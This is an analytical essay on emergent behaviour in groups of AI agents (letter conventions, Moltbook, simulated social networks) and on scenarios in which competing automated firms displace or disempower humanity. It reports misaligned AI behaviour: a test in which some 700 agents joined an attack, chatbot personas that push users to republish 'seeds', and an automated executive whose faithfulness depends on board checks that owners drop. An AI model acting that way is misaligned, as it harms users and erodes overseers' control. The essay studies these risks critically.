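Network effects are large changes in a group's behaviour that follow from small changes in its members or the links between them. Hammond and colleagues use 100 news articles to illustrate how errors build up along a chain. One model wrote ten factual questions about each article, and another repeatedly rewrote the article in different styles, answering the questions after each rewrite. Correct answers fell from about 96% to under 60% by the eighth rewrite. On average, each rewrite lost only about 6% of the remaining correct answers, which someone checking a single step might well accept.

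Developers and users create selection pressures by keeping some agents and dropping others. In an experiment by Vallinder and Hughes, agents played a game in which cooperation benefited the group, and later generations could inherit successful strategies. The same selection rule had different results depending on the model. Populations running on Claude cooperated 80 to 90% of the time throughout, while those running on GPT-4 began at around 70% and declined, and those on Gemini were often below 60%.

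Groups of agents can become unstable when the agents keep adapting to one another. A single program that uses Q-learning, the method in the pricing experiments, will settle on the best policy under modest conditions, but several learning together may keep cycling through policies. Groups of learning programs can also become chaotic, meaning that a tiny difference at the start leads to a very different outcome. Hammond and colleagues knew of no such chaos among the most advanced AI systems.

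Emergent agency means that a group has capabilities or goals that its members lack. In a February 2025 report, researchers give the hypothetical example of a set of moderation bots that gradually shifts the political views of a social network's users, although each bot only filters content or tries to keep users engaged. They call this part of the report speculative, and at the time they knew of no case of collective agency among agents based on language models.

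### Conventions that nobody chose

Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, tested whether agents would agree on a convention without anyone organising them. They put 24 agents into random pairs, and each picked one of ten letters. Both agents in a pair gained 100 points if they chose the same letter and lost 50 if they did not. Each agent could see its last five rounds but was not told that it belonged to a larger group.

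The researchers used Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and three versions of Meta's Llama, with one model per population. Every population came to use a single letter, within about 15 rounds for all but the oldest model. Populations of 200 agents also reached agreement.

Some letters won much more often than others. To find out why, the researchers limited the choice to Q and M. In 10,000 first choices, a version of Llama picked M 50.8% of the time, statistically indistinguishable from an even split. Its second choices were also close to even, but by the third it picked M 56.3% of the time. Positive feedback then strengthened this preference, because agents that encountered M more often also succeeded with it more often.

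The tilt came from how the model responded to its history. After playing M against a partner's Q, then Q against a partner's M, an agent chose M next in 84.8% of cases. With the letters swapped, it chose Q in only 45.1%. An agent with no preference between the letters would choose M in the first case as often as Q in the second.

Ashery and colleagues describe this as a collective bias that can arise without individual bias. That is true if individual bias means a preference on the first move. But the researchers found the asymmetry by testing single agents with different histories, so a thorough enough test of one agent would reveal it. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025) uses a stricter definition, under which behaviour is emergent only if the behaviour of the single components cannot explain it. The letter bias would probably not meet that definition.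 The warning still matters in practice because developers usually test a model's first answer, not its response to every possible history.

The researchers also let a population settle on one letter and then added agents that always played the other. Once there were enough of these committed agents, everyone else switched. The number needed varied enormously:

- In one Llama population, 2% was enough, which in a group of 48 is a single agent.
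- In another, the committed agents had to make up 67% of the population.
- A third abandoned its weaker letter with no committed agents at all.

An earlier experiment with people put the threshold at which a determined minority can overturn a group's convention at about 25%. In groups of language-model agents, resistance to such a minority depends on the model and on which convention the group holds, so an operator who tested one combination would learn little about others.

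### Measuring coordination

A group may look coordinated when its members are only reacting to the same signal. In *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2025), Christoph Riedl tried to distinguish actual coordination from such shared reactions. According to *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (2026), ten agents each proposed a whole number, and the numbers had to add up to a hidden target. The agents did not know the group's size or the others' guesses. After each round they learned only whether the total was too high or too low.

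Agents that all respond the same way have difficulty bringing the sum of their numbers to a target. Suppose the total for ten agents is 5 too high and each agent lowers its number by 1. The total falls by 10 and is now 5 too low. If every agent then adds 1, the total is 5 too high again, and the cycle can repeat forever. The identical corrections add up to an overcorrection, which is also what makes some negative feedback loops unstable. To hit the target, some agents have to change their numbers while others keep theirs.

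Riedl measured coordination with a method that divides up information. Suppose that A and B are two agents' guesses and F is the group's next result. What A and B together reveal about F has four parts:

$$I(A,B;F) = R + U_A + U_B + S$$

R is the redundant information that either guess would give alone. U_A is the information that only A's guess gives, and U_B is the information that only B's gives. S is the synergy, the information available only to someone who sees both guesses. For example, if two people each toss a coin, all of the information about whether the coins match is synergy, because you can't tell from either result alone but you can from both together.

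Groups that received only the task had strong synergy over time, but their members' actions hardly complemented one another. Riedl gave the agents in other groups different personalities, and in some of these groups also told them to think about what the others might do. Performance improved only when the agents both differed from one another and worked towards the same goal. Telling agents to think about the others made the group's behaviour much more stable.

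Synergy alone is therefore poor evidence of a collective goal, since groups with plenty of it could still be badly coordinated. The better groups pursued a goal together, but Riedl had given that goal to every member. The experiment did not find a hidden group goal, though its method for detecting teamwork among agents is useful to anyone looking for one.

### A social network that sorted itself by party

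In *Can We Fix Social Media?*, Larooij and Törnberg (2025) simulated a platform on which harm arose without anyone intending it. They created 500 users with backgrounds drawn from an American election survey and had GPT-4o-mini decide what each one did. At each of 10,000 steps, one randomly chosen user could write a post about a news item, repost something or follow someone. They ran the simulation five times.

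The users mostly followed people from their own party. Larooij and Törnberg measured this with an index equal to the share of links between parties minus the share within them. It averaged −0.84, which means about 8% of links crossed party lines. The most popular tenth of users had 75 to 80% of all followers, and a tenth of the posts received 90% of the reposts. More partisan users also had slightly more followers, but the correlation was 0.11, so partisanship accounts for only about 1% of the variation in follower counts.

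Larooij and Törnberg conclude that these problems can arise without a recommendation algorithm, but the basic version of their simulation contained a simple one. Each user saw five posts from accounts they followed and five from strangers, and a stranger's post was more likely to appear if others had reposted it. Only one of the six remedies, showing strangers' posts in chronological order, removed this ranking.

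| Version | Followers of the most popular user | Main effect |
|---|---|---|
| Basic platform | 203 | |
| Newest posts first | 56 | Attention much more equal, but partisan users gained influence |
| Popular posts shown less | 132 | Attention somewhat more equal |
| More posts from the other party | 188 | Little change |
| More empathetic and reasoned posts | 168 | More links across parties, but attention slightly more concentrated |
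| Follower and repost counts hidden | 190 | More following and reposting, with little change in who followed whom |
| Biographies hidden | 192 | Little change |

The comparison separates two processes that the paper's conclusion combines. Ranking by reposts caused much of the inequality, because popular posts became more visible and then more popular. Without this ranking, the largest following shrank by almost three quarters. The division by party remained, so in this model it does not depend on ranking but comes from thousands of separate decisions about whom to follow.

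No remedy solved every problem. Favouring empathetic and reasoned posts did the most to increase contact between the parties, but even that raised the share of links across party lines to only about 13%. Larooij and Törnberg made the remedies more extreme than a real company would accept, so they regard the effects as upper limits. They did not measure whether anyone's opinions became more extreme. The simulation models how people sort themselves and how attention concentrates on a few accounts without any user intending it.

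### How far simulated users can stand for people

Larooij and Törnberg got the same broad patterns with two other models, so a quirk of GPT-4o-mini is unlikely to explain them, but all three models could share a bias. Developers train language models on large amounts of writing about partisan behaviour, so a model asked to play a Republican or a Democrat may exaggerate that behaviour. The researchers call their findings a starting point and say that simulations of this kind are even harder to check against real data than older ones.

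*Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms* (2026), whose authors include researchers at Meta, reports one such check. The team showed real posts from X to 13,835 simulated users and tried three ways of increasing their engagement with verified news. Adding more news to the feed changed engagement in the same direction as in a comparable study of people, and by a similar amount after adjusting for how much news each study had added. The team did not compare the other two methods with results from people, including moving news to the top of the feed, which worked best in the simulation.

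Simulated users can therefore help researchers decide which ideas are worth testing on people. They may get the direction of an effect right, but they are much less reliable for thresholds. Depending on the model, changing the norm in the letter experiment took anything from no committed agents to a two-thirds majority of them, so a simulation could give almost any answer about how large a minority must be to change a social norm. Ashery and colleagues say that they were not using their agents as stand-ins for people.

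This limitation matters less for the danger of AI agents themselves. If companies deploy agents that run on these models, the danger depends on what the agents do, whether or not people would do the same.

### Moltbook

Moltbook, a forum open only to AI agents, launched in late January 2026. Within days, agents were claiming to be conscious, founding a religion about crustaceans and publishing manifestos against humanity. Elon Musk called it "the very early stages of the singularity." *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) treats Moltbook as a society without human users.

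That description is doubtful. *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) reports that the security company Wiz found about 17,000 human accounts behind a claimed 1.5 million agents. The site had left its database open, and people could post under any agent's name. Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute found that several of the most widely shared screenshots either traced back to human marketing accounts or showed posts that had never existed.

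Li tried to separate the agents' own activity from human prompting by looking at when they posted. The agents' software activates them on a schedule, usually at least four hours apart on Moltbook, so an agent left alone should post fairly regularly, while impromptu human requests make the timing irregular. For each agent, Li divided the standard deviation of the gaps between posts by their mean. Of the 9,838 agents with at least five posts, 15.3% had a ratio below 0.5, which Li counts as autonomous, and 54.8% had a ratio above 1, which Li counts as human-influenced. The rest were in between.

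The lower figure is probably too low. A waking agent does not always post. If it posts at a random fraction p of its check-ins, its ratio will be

$$c = \sqrt{1 - p}$$

An agent running without human intervention would thus have to post at more than three quarters of its check-ins to count as autonomous. An agent that posted at a tenth of its check-ins would have a ratio of 0.95. Ratios above 1 need another explanation, which could be human intervention, a change of settings or an unreliable computer.

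Li also looked for the first post on each of six themes that had attracted attention, and found that none came from a clearly autonomous agent. But Li could classify only four of the six authors by timing, three as irregular and one as in between. Four agents picked at random from those Li classified would include no autonomous one about half the time, so the finding is only weak evidence that people started the themes.

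Li's main check on the method was a shutdown that followed the security breach. Of the agents that posted in the first six hours after the restart, 87.7% had irregular timing, which Li takes as a sign that people were bringing them back. Li explains that scheduled agents had to wait for their owners to log them in again, but elsewhere attributes a high share of regular agents over the following days to their not needing this login. The paper also gives the length of the shutdown as 44 hours, although its start and end times are nearly 68 hours apart. Li acknowledges having no posts of known origin, and the method excluded 82% of the agents because they had posted too little.

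The open database and the traced screenshots are better evidence than the timing. Given this evidence, we cannot safely assume that an agent acting alone wrote any particular famous Moltbook post, but it does not show what share of ordinary posts people wrote.

Humans can also influence agents through standing instructions. Moltbook gave every agent a file that suggested topics, and the phrase "my human", which observers found striking, came from that file. *Form Without Function* (2026) separates the effects of such instructions from those of the underlying models by comparing the agents' behavior before and after the platform changed its rules. The amount of posting, commenting, voting and spam changed with the rules, but the agents' flattering tone, narrow vocabulary and similar personalities did not, which suggests that these traits came from the models.

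The agents showed little social behaviour. Li found that 93.8% of comments replied to a post rather than to another comment. When one agent commented on another's post, the other reciprocated about 1% of the time, compared with 20 to 30% in human networks. *Form Without Function* adds that the agents hardly ever argued and that their votes carried little information.

Other studies found that agents behaved more like people. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (2026) examined about 185,000 active agents and found many of the statistical patterns of human online communities, including in how activity and popularity are distributed. These patterns are weak evidence of social behaviour because very unequal popularity arises in many systems where attention attracts more attention.

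*MoltNet* (2026) followed 148,000 agents for a month, and its findings are harder to reconcile with the picture of an empty society. Agents posted more after receiving many upvotes, adopted the habits of the community they were posting in, and objected when others broke its norms. Hostile early posts made later replies more hostile, which is a positive feedback loop, but the loop was self-limiting because agents tended to drop out of a quarrel instead of escalating it.

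### Personas that users repost

Adele Lopez proposed a different kind of spread in *The Rise of Parasitic AI*, an essay published on the forum LessWrong in September 2025. Lopez had collected cases in which a chatbot, during long conversations, took on a persona that claimed to have awakened. The persona then encouraged the user to publish the persona's writings, including what Lopez calls "seeds", prompts meant to bring out a similar persona in other people's chatbots. In Lopez's account, the personas reproduce through their users, as a parasite does through its host, and those best at getting users to repost them become more common.

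This is selection if it meets Lewontin's three conditions. The first, variation, is easy to accept because personas vary across users, conversations and models.

Some personas plausibly spread more than others, since some prompts must attract more reposts and a persona that never asks for publication has less chance of spreading. But a collection of striking cases cannot show how large the difference is. Measuring it would require counting how many people tried each prompt, how many of them obtained a persona, and how many then posted a prompt of their own.

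Inheritance is the weakest part of the argument. A user can copy a prompt exactly, but the persona it produces also depends on the model and on the next user's conversation. Two personas may be similar because one descends from the other, or because the model tends to produce that character whenever people talk to it in a certain way. Similar personalities persisted on Moltbook whatever the platform's instructions, which suggests that the second explanation should be taken seriously. *MoltNet* found that agents drifted further from their declared personas the more they interacted.

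An experiment could test whether personas that spread through published prompts also evolve. Researchers would give each of many published prompts to several fresh copies of the same model, then check whether the resulting personas resemble the persona that wrote their prompt more closely than they resemble the personas that wrote the other prompts. If they do not, the personas are spreading without evolving, because the next generation does not inherit whatever made a persona successful.

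Lopez's cases therefore give good reason to worry about what some chatbots do to some users, and to think that personas and online posts form a feedback loop, but they don't demonstrate selection. If inheritance turns out to be strong, these personas will differ importantly from Tierra's parasites, which varied at random, because a language model can tailor a new prompt to what is likely to persuade the reader.

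### What would count as network-level agency

Hammond and colleagues suggest attributing a goal to a group only when doing so helps predict what the group will do. This is a sensible start, but the prediction may succeed simply because every member has the same goal. Three further tests make the standard stricter.

The goal has to survive the replacement of the members. Replacing one agent with another copy of the same model is too easy a test, because the new agent has the same tendencies. A fair test would bring in agents that have empty memories and run on a different model. In the letter experiment, every population used only one model, and the favoured letters differed between models, so nobody knows whether a convention would survive this test.

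The group also has to correct deviations. Agents in the letter experiment did this unintentionally. An agent that used the wrong letter lost points and, in the two-letter version, nearly always switched after its first failure. The objections that *MoltNet* recorded are closer to deliberate enforcement, but they count as correction only if the offender then changes. A group of models that all produce the same kind of complaint might object to a breach without changing the offender's behavior.

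Finally, newcomers have to acquire the goal accurately, or it will drift. This may be hard, since the news articles lost about 6% of their answerable questions at each rewrite. If ten facts each have a 94% chance of surviving a rewrite, independently of one another, all ten survive only about 55% of the time. By the error-threshold formula, an intact version would then need to leave about 1.8 copies for every one that a competitor leaves in order to persist. The rewriting model was told to change the style, so agents that pass on a text word for word would do much better. A single letter is also far easier to pass on than a plan.

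The letter convention comes closest to passing all three tests, but it is not a goal. Each agent acted to earn points, regardless of which letter won. A group with a goal of its own would look for a way to restore the letter M if an outsider blocked it. Nothing suggests that this population would have done so, and none of these studies reports such behaviour.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in August 2026 that about 700 of some 1,200 OpenAI agents joined an attack during a test that July. Harmful collective action by AI agents is therefore no longer hypothetical, though we cannot tell from the number of participants whether the group had a goal beyond those of its members.

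### Harm, persistence and countermeasures

Apart from that attack, the harm in these cases was modest. The experiments hurt nobody. Moltbook exposed its users' login keys and filled with spam. A cryptocurrency associated with it rose by 1,800% on the idea that the machines were sentient, and the last buyers probably lost money. Agents that can act on one another could conceivably do much more serious harm. Hammond and colleagues cite a study in which one manipulated image spread harmful instructions through a simulated network of up to a million agents. The number of steps this took grew only with the logarithm of the network's size, which means the infection multiplied at each step, as the Slammer worm did.

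A convention among agents can outlast whatever started it. In the letter experiment, a population that had agreed on a letter usually kept using it indefinitely, even after the early coincidences that favoured it had dropped out of every agent's five-round memory. Only a stronger rival convention or a large enough minority can end such an agreement.

On Moltbook, countermeasures worked when they did not depend on the agents' cooperation. *Form Without Function* found that hard limits changed behaviour overnight, while agents largely ignored gentle guidance. Li suspects that one person ran the four accounts that wrote about a third of all comments in the early data, nearly all of them on one day. Their share then fell to 0.5%, but new accounts with different timing patterns took over some of the mass commenting. This adaptation seems to have come from the people running the accounts, who had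 a reason to keep posting.

Moltbook could impose a limit on every agent because one operator controlled the site. No single operator controls agents that belong to many companies and communicate across the open internet. Someone who wanted to change a harmful convention among them would have to persuade many owners to act, or introduce enough committed agents to make the rest switch, without knowing in advance whether that would take one agent in fifty or two in three.

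## An automated economy that displaces people

In March 2021, the AI researcher Andrew Critch described how competition between automated companies could create a harmful pattern that no single company can stop and that eventually kills everyone. Nothing like this "production web" scenario has happened, and nobody has tested it as a whole. But it started a useful dispute over whether competition alone could cause a catastrophe, or whether the AI systems would also have to fail the people they work for.

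### The production web

Critch (2021), in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, starts with software that can study a company's cash flow, work and staff relations and recommend more profitable decisions. The story then goes as follows:

1. Managers find that the software can run their teams directly. Companies use it to replace managers, sometimes even chief executives, and companies that hold back fall behind.
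2. The most automated companies negotiate fastest, so they increasingly trade with one another. Together with robotic manufacturers, those in materials, property, construction and utilities form a web that needs nothing from companies outside it.
3. One company extends the software to engineering, including upgrades to the software itself. Within a few years, most companies in the web have replaced all their workers, with generous retirement packages.
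4. Human-run banks are too slow for the web, so its companies switch to digital currencies and regulators lose the paper trail. Goods are cheap and plentiful, which makes it hard to convince a court that the companies harm consumers.
5. Even board members can't tell whether the companies serve people or merely appease them. By the time people are certain that the companies' objectives threaten human survival, the facilities are too well defended, and too necessary to daily life, to shut down.
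6. The companies gradually use up or destroy things that people need and machines don't, such as farmland, drinking water and oxygen.

For most of the story people get richer, and nobody attacks them. The ending is severe because the process does not limit itself soon enough. The Slammer worm slowed once it had filled the network links it was using, but the production web uses up the resources people need to live, and it can run without people.

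### Changing who does what

Critch tells the story four times with different details:

| Version | What is different |
|---|---|
| 1a | Management software comes first, and the companies abandon human-run banks |
| 1b | Coding software comes first, so engineers lose their jobs before managers do |
| 1c | Some banks automate and regulators demand detailed reports, but countries with looser rules attract the companies and boom, so stricter countries relax their rules or fall behind |
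| 1d | Automated trading organisations spread within months, and in the second year factories that build more factories begin to cover the Earth |

All four versions end in extinction. Critch uses them to illustrate a "robust agent-agnostic process", which tends to run its course whichever agents carry out its steps. A group of friends walking to a restaurant is a harmless example. The process is robust because if one of them gets distracted, the others keep going and the straggler catches up. It is agent-agnostic because different people can lead at different times. Critch adds that it may be easier to persuade the whole group to go elsewhere than to persuade one member to leave. By analogy, changing the rules for every company might work better than correcting or closing one of them.

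Critch attributes the robustness to competition, which he calls a control loop. A control loop brings a system back on course after a disturbance. If a company slows down because it keeps its managers, faster companies take its customers, and the economy as a whole keeps speeding up. This is negative feedback, but the story also has positive feedback, because automated engineers improve the software that automates more engineering.

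Critch advises against treating such processes as agents because he thinks the confusion would outweigh the benefit. He also does not think all of them are harmful, and he endorses a proposal for companies to compete at providing good AI regulation.

The four versions explain the concept well, but they are not evidence that the outcome is robust, because Critch wrote the same ending for each. They also assume that much of the economy always adopts the most efficient method available. One reader objected that customers may rebel and that large firms can stay inefficient for a long time. Lasting differences in efficiency between today's firms support this objection, though those differences may shrink if companies can copy software instead of retraining people.

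### Which decision abandons the owners?

Paul Christiano, who works on AI alignment, accepted that competition would push companies to automate, produce and invest as efficiently as they could. He objected that such competition does not determine what happens to the proceeds.

An automated steel company could have an AI with intent alignment, meaning that it tries to do what the company's owners want. Such a company would replace its managers, trade with other automated companies and grow as fast as its rivals. It would use some of its profits to buy the food and clean water its owners want. If these ran short, it would work as hard to secure them as other systems work to secure electricity for their factories. Christiano asked Critch to name the decision by which such a company would abandon its owners.

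He saw two possible answers. Aligned chief executives might hand control to systems that are not aligned, but then the disaster would depend on a failure of alignment. Or they might have to give people less and less to survive against rivals, in which case Critch would need to explain what the trade-off is and why it is so steep.

Christiano also asked where the goal of maximising production comes from. Competition rewards companies that produce, but it does not require anyone to value production for its own sake, and companies today produce mainly to get something else. If no participant has the goal, it would have to belong to what Christiano called a "new distributed consequentialism", a pursuit of outcomes spread across many systems. He pointed out that Critch had not described what this would be like or how it would arise, and Critch's story provides no evidence of such network-level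 agency.

### What it costs to care about people

Owners who spend part of their income on living well have less to invest, so owners who invest everything will gradually overtake them. Christiano thought this effect was too slow to matter. In his example, the average owner reinvests 99% of income and one owner reinvests 95%. He estimated that this owner's share of the economy would fall by about half by the time the economy had grown 10,000-fold.

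A simple model gives an even smaller loss. Suppose that everyone earns the same return, one owner reinvests a fraction s of it, and the average owner reinvests $\bar{s}$. The owner's wealth then grows at $s/\bar{s}$ times the rate of the economy. When the economy has grown by a factor G, the owner's share has changed by a factor of

$$G^{\,s/\bar{s}\,-\,1}$$

With an average of 99% and G = 10,000, the results are:

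| Share of income reinvested | Growth in the owner's wealth | New share of the economy, relative to the old |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | about 6,900-fold | 69% |
| 50% | about 105-fold | 1% |
| 25% | about 10-fold | 0.1% |

Christiano put the current global savings rate at 25%. Owners who kept saving at that rate would become ten times richer while losing almost all of their influence over the economy. So competition in saving could marginalise people without making them poor.

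The model's result may not hold if property is insecure, and Christiano himself thought that competition would do most of its harm through war or seizures of property. It may also fail if food and land become expensive faster than people become rich. The result does not cover people who own no shares, because wealth of zero stays at zero however fast the economy grows. Christiano's argument therefore applies much better to owners than to people who live on their wages.

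### Boards that stop checking

Critch answered with a story about a board of directors and its automated chief executive. At first they meet regularly, and the board corrects decisions it dislikes. Then the directors notice that the meetings slow the company down, so they tell the AI to meet with them less often. It may warn them that its decisions will match their wishes less closely, but they tell it to go ahead. Every board would prefer that all boards slow down, but they fail to agree to do so, partly because competition law restricts such agreements.

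On this account, the owners lose control through a series of instructions they themselves gave. Critch calls this a failure of bargaining. He thought industry already had strong reasons to make AI do what its owners want, and he wanted more researchers to study how companies and countries could reach and keep agreements.

Christiano replied that this AI is plainly misaligned. Someone who returns your property only if you check on them every day is the wrong person to look after it, even if you stopped checking because of your rivals' impatience. An aligned chief executive would keep trying to do what the board wanted after the board stopped meeting.

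How often an aligned system needs correcting therefore matters a lot. One participant in the discussion suggested that the two men might be imagining different kinds of meeting. If a small team can correct the AI in a couple of days, it was only slightly misaligned, and impatience could be the main problem. If correction takes a large part of the effort that went into training the AI, the misalignment is serious.

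Under the growth formula, a company's owners lose about a third of their share during a 10,000-fold expansion if human checks slow its growth by 4%, and 99% if the checks halve its growth rate. Christiano expected the competitive disadvantage from supervision to be very small unless alignment proved difficult. Critch expected it to be large while rivals were willing to skip the checks. Neither measured it.

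Another reader asked why the automated chief executives, which negotiate so well in the story, would not see the danger and arrange a slowdown. Critch expected AI systems to agree more easily on simple objectives such as production than on complicated ones such as protecting human values. He suggested that the parts of each society that maximise production might cooperate so well that they overwhelm the societies they came from. Christiano did not see why they would. He argued that an American manufacturer that freely shared its methods with a Chinese rival would lose business, so competition should remove such companies. Critch replied that two companies might still charge each other less if both gained, but this falls short of the broad cooperation his argument requires.

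### Do small errors compound?

Critch objected that Christiano was treating alignment as something a system either has or lacks. He thinks of it as a matter of degree, and warned that a number very close to 1 can behave quite differently from 1 itself. His example was 0.9999 multiplied by itself a million times:

$$0.9999^{1{,}000{,}000} \approx 3.7 \times 10^{-44}$$

If each of a million independent decisions has a 99.99% chance of being right, the chance that all of them are right is about 4 in 10 to the power 44, which is effectively zero. But on average, only 100 of the decisions would be wrong. A company can survive 100 bad decisions in a million, so the calculation is alarming only if a single error is enough to cause disaster.

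The multiplication also applies if each decision preserves 99.99% of whatever alignment is left and nothing ever restores the rest. This is closer to Critch's story, in which control slips away gradually. But then everything depends on how often someone corrects the drift. Suppose that each board meeting restores alignment completely:

| Decisions between meetings | Alignment left just before a meeting |
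|---|---|
| 100 | 99% |
| 1,000 | 90% |
| 10,000 | 37% |
| 100,000 | 0.005% |

Without frequent board meetings, an otherwise harmless error rate becomes disastrous. This supports Critch's concern about boards that drop oversight to keep pace, especially since faster companies make more decisions between meetings.

However, the calculation assumes that only the board corrects errors. A system trying to serve its owners would also try to find and fix its own mistakes. Critch doubted that imperfectly aligned systems would do this reliably. Nobody has shown how well they would do it over a million consequential decisions, so the figure of 0.9999 illustrates a possible danger but does not measure how likely it is.

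Christiano was willing to treat alignment as a matter of degree, but whatever score the systems in the story received, he regarded them as a gross failure because they know of actions that would be far better for their owners and do not care.

### Would governments let it happen?

Carl Shulman, another researcher, doubted that governments would let this happen. He argued that the United States, its allies and China control a large part of the world economy and an even larger part of the AI industry. They regulate companies and invade small countries for much weaker reasons than imminent extinction. Honest AI advisers would tell leaders that unregulated competition was going to kill them too. Few enough governments would be involved for them to bargain, and each could afford to give up some growth.

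Shulman conceded that the United States and China might knowingly take enormous risks even with good advice, although he thought they probably would not. His argument also depends on a few countries staying well ahead. If small states or firms could match them, an agreement between the leaders would no longer be enough.

Critch answered with a slower version of the race. Within one country, a group that cares more about efficiency than about people gains influence through changes too small to alarm anyone. The country pulls ahead, and its rival tolerates a similar group to keep up. The AI systems serve these groups faithfully, but the groups do not care enough about human survival. This disaster involves no failure of intent alignment, but it requires people with dangerous values to win. Christiano asked why they would, since people who care about human welfare can also invest in future influence.

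Another participant offered a military example in which leaders hand decisions to AI systems that are loyal but bad at bargaining, and those systems make threats that neither side can withdraw. Shulman replied that a system powerful enough to receive such authority should be able to predict the risk and warn its leaders. Shulman is probably right if the system's abilities develop evenly, but leaders could see it do well at other tasks and wrongly assume it is equally good at avoiding war.

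In the same discussion, Critch's personal estimate was a 10% or higher chance of a race like this ending in human extinction this century. Shulman's own judgement was that reasonably effective intent alignment would remove most of the risk.

### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) extends the argument from companies to culture and the state. It argues that large institutions serve people partly because people steer them deliberately, for example by voting or choosing what to buy, but more because institutions have always needed people to function.

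In the United States, about 60% of national income goes to labour, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of GDP. Companies therefore need workers, and they need customers with wages to spend. Governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, any of whom can refuse to cooperate. Even a harmful ideology needs living followers and tends to disappear if it kills them.

This dependence makes many human disasters self-limiting. Kulveit and colleagues note that societies that failed to meet basic human needs eventually collapsed. AI could remove that limit by replacing people in doing work, fighting wars and spreading ideas, so an institution could keep functioning after it stopped supporting people.

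The main historical comparison is with "rentier states", which rely on income such as oil revenue instead of taxes on their citizens and tend to depend less on public consent. A government funded by taxes on AI companies might become similar. The comparison is suggestive but not decisive, because Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one. When a government depends less on its citizens, the damage may be smaller if institutions are already strong.

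The state could replace lost wages by taxing AI companies and paying everyone an income, but Kulveit and colleagues warn that this would only move the problem. Citizens who once funded the government would now depend on it, while the government would no longer depend on them. The companies would also have money to spend on lobbying and advertising, and each political success could make them richer. Such feedback could make failures in the economy, culture and the state reinforce one another.

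Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people may live well but have less and less say in what the economy produces, like the low savers in the table above. In absolute disempowerment, people can no longer get basic necessities, perhaps because machines outbid them for land and energy. Kulveit and colleagues regard the loss of control as a catastrophe even if living standards hold up, so asking only whether people would starve addresses just part of their claim.

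The paper also quotes Critch's 2024 estimate of a 50% chance that humanity gradually cedes control to AI and dies out as a result. He placed most of that risk between 2030 and 2040. His earlier "10% or more" was a lower bound, so the two figures do not necessarily contradict each other, but the later one is far more specific than the published arguments can justify.

### Aligned to whom?

Kulveit and colleagues argue that aligning individual AI systems with their designers' intentions would not be enough. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, disagreed in a discussion with Jan Kulveit. He argued that if AI systems did what their users wanted, people could ask them where each form of government was likely to lead and avoid those that would leave everyone powerless. He accepted that problems requiring coordination might be an exception.

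Kulveit asked who would be the "we" asking these questions. He imagined an AI adviser that confirms the danger and recommends sweeping government reform, but refuses to help with anything that might destabilise the government. He also argued that many systems would be aligned to institutions, which serve people much less well than they appear to. Greenblatt agreed that aligning every AI to something like a charity's mission would cause trouble, but he did not count that as solving alignment for individual users.

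Some of the disagreement is therefore about whom the AI serves. Companies already serve their share price rather than the people who own the shares, which partly answers Christiano's question about the abandoned owners. One participant in the 2021 discussion pointed out that a company can raise its share price by polluting the town where a shareholder lives. An AI that faithfully maximised the price would do the same.

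Greenblatt and Kulveit still disagreed about whether people could lose power if everyone had a faithful personal AI. Kulveit's side maintained that they could. This is plausible for someone without property or political influence, whose AI would have little to bargain with. It is harder to see how everyone could lose at once if their AIs also controlled the world's wealth and weapons, since some of those AIs should notice and be able to act.

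*thoughts on gradual disempowerment* takes this criticism further, arguing that the most convincing versions of the scenario either rely on misaligned AI or leave a few people with all the power. Its author had not heard of a version that avoids both and is about as plausible as an AI takeover or an AI-assisted coup. The essay treats one version as distinct, in which AI systems are moderately misaligned but do not seek power.

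The best reply to the stronger claims in *Gradual Disempowerment* is that the owners of AI might keep control while everyone else loses it. That result may be terrible, but it is not the loss of control by all humans that the paper describes. The difference might not matter much to most people, but it matters for prevention, because a small group that keeps control could still choose to share it.

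*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) reduces the scenario to a short chain in which AI becomes capable, spreads, and takes people's jobs, and people then cannot afford to live. The last step does not follow automatically, since someone without wages may still have savings, benefits or a vote. Under the forum post for *Gradual Disempowerment*, a commenter asked Kulveit and colleagues for more concrete scenarios and empirical claims. The request is fair, because they explain in detail why pressures to replace people exist but say much less about how strong those pressures are compared with the forces opposing them.

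### What pushes back

*Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) makes that gap its central criticism. Jedlička, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, argues that Kulveit and colleagues include only feedback that makes the danger worse. In their scenario, society slides towards disaster without meaningful opposition. Real people form movements, change their minds and fight over new technology, and can do so before it arrives. If enough customers believe a bank is about to fail, their withdrawals can bring it down. Beliefs about AI could likewise change events, regardless of what AI can do. Jedlička calls a sudden social upheaval caused by the expectation of advanced AI a "social singularity".

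The criticism is somewhat too strong, because Kulveit and colleagues do discuss resistance. They expect it to weaken as companies gain political influence and governments use AI to predict and suppress protest, but they think people can still intervene. The disagreement is about timing. Workers can strike while companies still need them, and soldiers can refuse orders while armies still consist of people, so resistance is strongest before the transition has gone far.

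Resistance might not make the transition safe. Like other late corrections, it could overshoot. Jedlička expects that major social conflict may accompany the spread of AI. Such conflict might prevent the quiet decline that Kulveit and colleagues describe but still do great harm.

### Evidence that would separate the sides

Kulveit and colleagues propose measuring how much of GDP goes to AI, how many major corporate decisions AI makes, and how much money it spends without supervision. These figures would be useful, but they would not settle the dispute between Critch and Christiano. Both expect companies to hand over most decisions to AI, but they disagree about whether the benefits will keep reaching people and whether people can take control back.

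Their arguments suggest different results for four measurements:

| What to measure | If competition is enough to cause the harm | If the harm requires misaligned AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of human checks | High, and rising as rivals speed up | Low once AI reliably does what its owners want |
| Owners' consumption as wages lose importance | Eventually falls | Holds up |
| Attempts to reverse automation | Fail even when the AI cooperates | Fail mainly when the AI resists or deceives |
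| Warnings from AI advisers | Leaders hear them but cannot agree to act | Leaders act on them, so the dangerous cases are those without honest warnings |

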